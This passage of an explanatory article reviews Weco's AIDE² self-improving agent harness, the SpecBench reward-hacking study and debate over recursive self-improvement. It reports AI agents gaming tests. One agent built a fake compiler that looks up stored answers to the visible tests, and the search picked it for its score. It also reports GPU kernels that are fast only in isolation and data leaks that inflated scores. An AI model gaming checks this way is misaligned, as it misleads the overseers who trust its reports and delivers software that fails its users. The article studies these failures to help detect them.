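| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0% ± 0.9 |
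| Step-47 agent | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7% ± 1.2 |
| Final agent | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, and by wide margins on the three with more than one task. The evidence that it also beat Weco's engineers is weaker.

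The gap is clearest on ALE-Bench, a set of difficult optimization problems from programming contests. But the starting agent had already matched the human-built one there, 1536 to 1511. Two years of engineering had apparently given the human-built agent no advantage on this kind of problem, so beating it means less than the 254-point gain over the starting agent.

The MLE-bench Lite score here is the share of human entrants the agent would have beaten, rather than the medal rate. The final agent leads the human-built one by 0.014, which is about as large as the uncertainty in the difference. The step-47 agent's lead of 0.022 is more convincing, but relying on it means choosing the better of two versions after seeing their results.

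Of the four, only WeatherBench 2 comes from a field unlike anything in the run. The agents had to improve a physics-based weather model, and the score is the gain in forecasting skill over the original. Both evolved agents found nearly the same set of changes in all three of their runs, while the starting agent and the human-built agent each found something comparable at most once. This is a promising sign that the new harness searches more reliably, but it comes from one task with three independent runs per agent, and it may depend on a single good idea that happened to suit the new search.

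The final agent and the human-built agent scored about the same on *FML-bench*, 19.9% and 19.6%. The score is the improvement over a published method, as a share of the metric's full range. The May 2026 version of the benchmark has 18 machine-learning research problems, in areas such as privacy, fairness and causality. Every agent uses the same language model and code editor, so differences in score come from how the agents search.

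Zhengyao Jiang is also an author of that paper, which gives Weco as his affiliation. His involvement matters a little because Weco cites the benchmark as evidence that its human-built agent is among the strongest available. That agent scored 19.6%, only just above the second version of The AI Scientist at 19.3% and Autoresearch at 19.2%. Autoresearch is a simple program by Andrej Karpathy that keeps a change only if the score improves. The original AIDE ranked in the middle of the six agents in the benchmark paper. The first version of The AI Scientist, which had beaten AIDE in the 2025 tests, ranked near the bottom.

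In these tests, greedy search did well when many small changes helped, and broader search did better when few did. An agent called AdaptiveSearch, which starts greedy and broadens its search when progress stalls, beat all six. Weco left AdaptiveSearch out of its own comparison because the benchmark's creators had built the agent.

### Less reward hacking

The run also seems to have made the agents less prone to reward hacking, although the grade did not measure this. Weco's team had the agents speed up GPU kernels timed in isolation, then used the finished kernels to train three neural networks. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it ran more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half of that gain in real training.

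The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 32% for the final one and 39% for the human-built one. In July, Jiang and colleagues had reported 63%, 34% and 42%. Across the 38 combinations of kernel and network, the final agent had about three fewer cases than the human-built one, a gap too small to show a real difference. It had about nine fewer than the starting agent, which is more persuasive. The definition is also broad, since a kernel can lose its speed in a real network without the agent having exploited anything.

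### Is the improved agent a better improver?

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) distinguishes repeated improvement from recursive improvement, in which a system's gains make it better at producing further gains. Weco's team tested for recursive improvement with what they call the ignition test. They put the step-47 agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Both had to make improvements starting from the step-47 agent's own code, in three runs of 50 steps each.

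The step-47 agent's runs ended at an average grade of 0.780, and the human-built agent's at 0.782. The step-47 agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, while the human-built agent took about 40. That would be a real advantage if more runs confirmed it. Weco's team calls the test inconclusive because results varied too much between runs and more runs would have cost too much. The results still suggest that the step-47 agent is not obviously worse in the role.

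The main run had also ended at 0.778. Perhaps there was little left to gain on these tasks with this model, in which case even a much better improver would have finished at about the same level. Harder tasks might reveal a difference between the two agents, but Weco has not reported such a test.

### What stayed fixed

Only the harness changed during the run. The agents being revised used Gemini 3 Flash, the agent revising them used Claude Opus 4.7, and neither model received further training. The Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"), describes current systems of this kind as local loops, in which AI does much of the work while people set the goals, tests and budgets. This was true of AIDE², for which Weco chose the tasks and the rule for accepting a rewrite.

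A better harness can still make up for a weaker model on some tasks. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the starting one. Part of that gap may come from the starting harness's overlong prompts, which cut short 48 runs in this set of tests. The gains from the final harness were smaller on MLE-bench Lite, where Fable 5 did about equally well in either harness.

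## What Jiang says about automating machine-learning research

In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair on 1 July 2026, Jiang argued that agents will take over much of the work of implementing, testing and combining ideas in machine-learning research, while people will decide what the agents should aim for. This fits Weco's experiments so far, in which people supplied nearly all of Aiden's ideas and Weco chose the tasks for AIDE². It is less clear that this division of work will last. Jiang sells this kind of tool, and so has a reason to tell engineers that it will make their skills more valuable.

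### Execution as the bottleneck

Jiang conceded that none of Aiden's strengths sound "very sexy", but said that "execution is mostly the bottleneck". On this view, the frontier usually moves when someone believes in an existing idea and works hard to make it succeed. The abandoned ideas Aiden picked up in Parameter Golf are a good example, because anyone could have read about them and the hard part was getting them to run.

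Parameter Golf was a favorable case for automation, though, with short training runs, a precise score and a steady supply of new ideas. When ideas are that plentiful, whoever can test them fastest has a large advantage. We can learn much less from the contest about research in which one experiment takes weeks or nobody has agreed on what to measure.

Jiang also expects human creativity to become more valuable, but the evidence is mixed. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* cites work in which judges rated research ideas from language models as more novel than those of human experts. The models' advantage narrowed once researchers tried the ideas out. So people may remain better at recognizing which ideas will work, even if they are no better at producing new ones.

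### The comparison with training a model

Jiang's main analogy starts from a 2017 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who told programmers that gradient descent could write better code than they could. Gradient descent trains a neural network by gradually adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Trained networks did replace a lot of hand-written code, but software engineering survived, and training networks became a well-paid job. Jiang expects automated research to change machine-learning engineering in a similar way.

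An agent like AIDE changes code, whereas gradient descent changes parameters. The evaluation replaces the loss function and the training data, because it determines which changes count as progress. If it measures the wrong thing, a better search will only find the wrong answer faster. Jiang concludes that a company with private data, or an unusually good understanding of what matters in its field, can build an evaluation that competitors can't copy.

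The existing codebase corresponds to the network's architecture. Two architectures may be able to represent the same function, but one learns it far more easily. Similarly, the way engineers have divided a program into parts makes some changes easy for an agent and others awkward, which biases its search from the start.

The analogy is useful but limited. Unlike gradient descent, which doesn't understand its loss function, an agent can read a test and work out how to pass it without doing the task. The history is also less reassuring than Jiang suggests, because after 2017 people moved into training models, which is the work AIDE automates.

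### The fraud-detection case

Jiang supports his claim that code structure matters with a project in which Weco used an agent to improve a fraud-detection system. The agent was working on preprocessing, which prepares raw data for a model. At first, a single function handled both the training and test data. The scores looked excellent, but information from the test data had leaked into training, so they didn't measure how well the system would do on new transactions.

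AI Engineer's write-up of the talk illustrates the problem with training values of 10 and 20, a test value of 100, and preprocessing that subtracts the average from each value. The average should be calculated from the training values alone, which gives 15. A function that sees all three values could use 43.3 instead, and the training data would then carry information about the test value.

Weco rewrote the interface so that test data could no longer reach the training step. A slide shows instances of reward hacking falling from 13 to zero. Jiang did not describe the dataset or how Weco detected the leaks. The count of 13 is hard to interpret without knowing how many programs Weco checked, and the fall to zero is unsurprising because the new interface blocked the way the data had leaked. The engineering lesson is still sensible, since blocking a shortcut is more reliable than asking an agent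 not to use it. Jiang acknowledged that an agent could find another way to cheat.

### SpecBench

Jiang had published more systematic evidence two months earlier, in a paper written with three others at Weco. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured reward hacking in long programming tasks.

The benchmark has 30 tasks, from a parser for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel at about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A separate set of held-out tests combines those features, as a real user would. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test may require all three in a single query. The reward hacking gap is the difference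 between the two pass rates:

`gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests`

Every task comes with a reference program that passes both sets, so a gap of zero is possible.

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. They combined each agent with three search methods, including AIDE. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their held-out results were often much worse. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and held-out results was 43 to 48 points under all three search methods. AIDE gave Codex its best held-out results but gave OpenCode its largest gap, so tree search did not reliably prevent the gap or consistently cause it.

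The gap was larger on bigger tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. With an R² of 0.21, size alone is a poor predictor of the gap on any particular task. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became more severe.

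Four of the programs show how different the causes can be:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table "compiler" | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with isolated features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The first two came from a single run in which AIDE directed Codex. Codex wrote a real 7,900-line compiler, which translates programs into instructions a machine can run, but later produced a fake one. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The fake compiler looks up each test program and returns the stored output. AIDE chose it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher. AIDE lost medals on MLE-bench because of the same weakness, often submitting the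 wrong script from its tree, but the consequences here are much worse.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but failed together, as in the database. Zhao and colleagues say that this is not deliberate reward hacking, although their measure counts it. So their finding that weaker models have larger gaps could mean that these models cheat more or that they write worse software.

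The last row, Claude's C Compiler, has a different explanation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler in a separate project, under continuous human supervision according to Zhao and colleagues. Its developers had tested it on a large collection of valid programs, most of which it handled well. It failed mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject, and the earlier tests had never checked for this. This looks more like an omission than a hack, but it supports Jiang's point that the choice of tests shapes the result.

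SpecBench also suggests that good evaluations are harder to design than the talk implies. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task, it grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy so many demands on closely connected code. Better tests helped much more when the agent could do the work but lacked a signal to do it than when the work was too difficult for it.

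Zhao and colleagues also warn in the paper that they expect reward hacking to get worse as agents take on longer tasks. They released the benchmark so that organizations could check agents before relying on them. The closing slides of Jiang's talk are more cheerful, describing "an exciting time to be an AI engineer, not a worrying one", but they are about careers rather than the paper's subject, which is whether the software works.

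### How far Weco thinks self-improvement has gone

On 10 July 2026 Weco published a scale for recursive self-improvement, which the software company iCompaas reproduces in its *RSI Lab*. At Level 0, an autonomous system does all the research needed to improve itself, but more slowly than people would. At Level 1, it improves itself more efficiently than people could improve it by hand. At Level 2, or "ignition", its newer versions are also better at making improvements. At Level 3, those gains outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements, so progress accelerates even if the effort stays the same.

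Weco puts its own AIDE² at Level 1 and thinks the Darwin Gödel Machine is probably at Level 0. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a population of coding agents, picks one and has a language model modify it to try to improve its coding, according to Slashdot's *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick*, which excerpts a June 2025 IEEE Spectrum article.

The case for Level 1 rests largely on comparing eight days of automated work with two years of human engineering. That comparison overstates the loop's advantage, because the same two years of engineering went into the agent that proposed the rewrites. The engineers also had a broader job, since a commercial agent has to work with existing product features and infrastructure. The paper acknowledges that the evolved agents are complex, hard to interpret and potentially harder to deploy. AIDE² found real improvements, but the results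 don't show that it would beat a team of engineers given the same starting code, budget and goal.

Weco does not claim to have reached Level 2. In Weco's 14 July announcement of AIDE², as quoted by the software company Noqta, Jiang and colleagues wrote that "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system". An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster until they far exceed human abilities. They also predicted that the system would only get better.

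The September paper explains why ignition matters. Each further gain in research tends to take more work as the easy discoveries run out. A system that improves itself can reverse this trend only if it also gets better at improving. Weco's ignition test was inconclusive, and the main run shows no sign of acceleration either, since AIDE² accepted two rewrites in its first six steps and five in the next 79. A single rewrite accepted because of a lucky grade can also set the loop back, because every later proposal builds on it.

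### Whether people keep the higher role

Jiang says engineers will move "up the stack, not out of it". AIDE² complicates this because it automated part of the work of designing a harness, which is arguably higher-level than writing the scripts the harness produces. According to the paper, such a loop shifts some of the bottleneck from expert engineering to computing power. iCompaas offers a reading more favorable to Jiang, in which something always stays fixed for the system to optimize against, and that fixed layer moves upward as more of the work is automated. In AIDE², the fixed layer included the hidden grades and the budgets.

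Even on that reading, it is unclear how many people the higher layer needs. Parameter Golf had about 1,000 entrants trying to improve the score, and presumably a far smaller group designed the contest. Jiang is right that a bad design would have wasted everyone's effort, but that doesn't mean there will be design jobs for everyone whose execution work an agent takes over.

For now, there is good support for the claim that people are still needed. Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, says in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026) that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. Yang considers verification, or judging whether a result is any good, the main obstacle to autonomous systems. The fake compiler is a clear example of this problem. Anthropic's experience also supports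 the claim that people are needed. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude models write about 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code, but according to Schlak, developers still have to check the code line by line.

Other researchers think these obstacles are temporary. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told Schlak that solutions already exist for all of them and only need refining. In July 2026 Clune gave self-improving AI about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five. Clune also has a stake in the answer, because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that has raised more than $650 million to build an AI that poses and solves its own research questions.

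In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic takes a position between the two. It says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. It does not consider this outcome inevitable, but warns that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Yang's account of today's models is compatible with both this warning and Clune's forecast, so Jiang's claim is fairly convincing as a description of mid-2026 but much less certain as a prediction about the next five years.

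*Self-Improving AI* (2025) proposes instead that people and AI systems work together at every stage of research. They would jointly analyze errors, design infrastructure, write up results and develop the values that guide the AI. This would probably be slower than leaving the execution to agents, but it would keep people close to the code and the failed cases. They would then have a better chance of noticing, for example, that a compiler with a 97% score cannot compile anything new.
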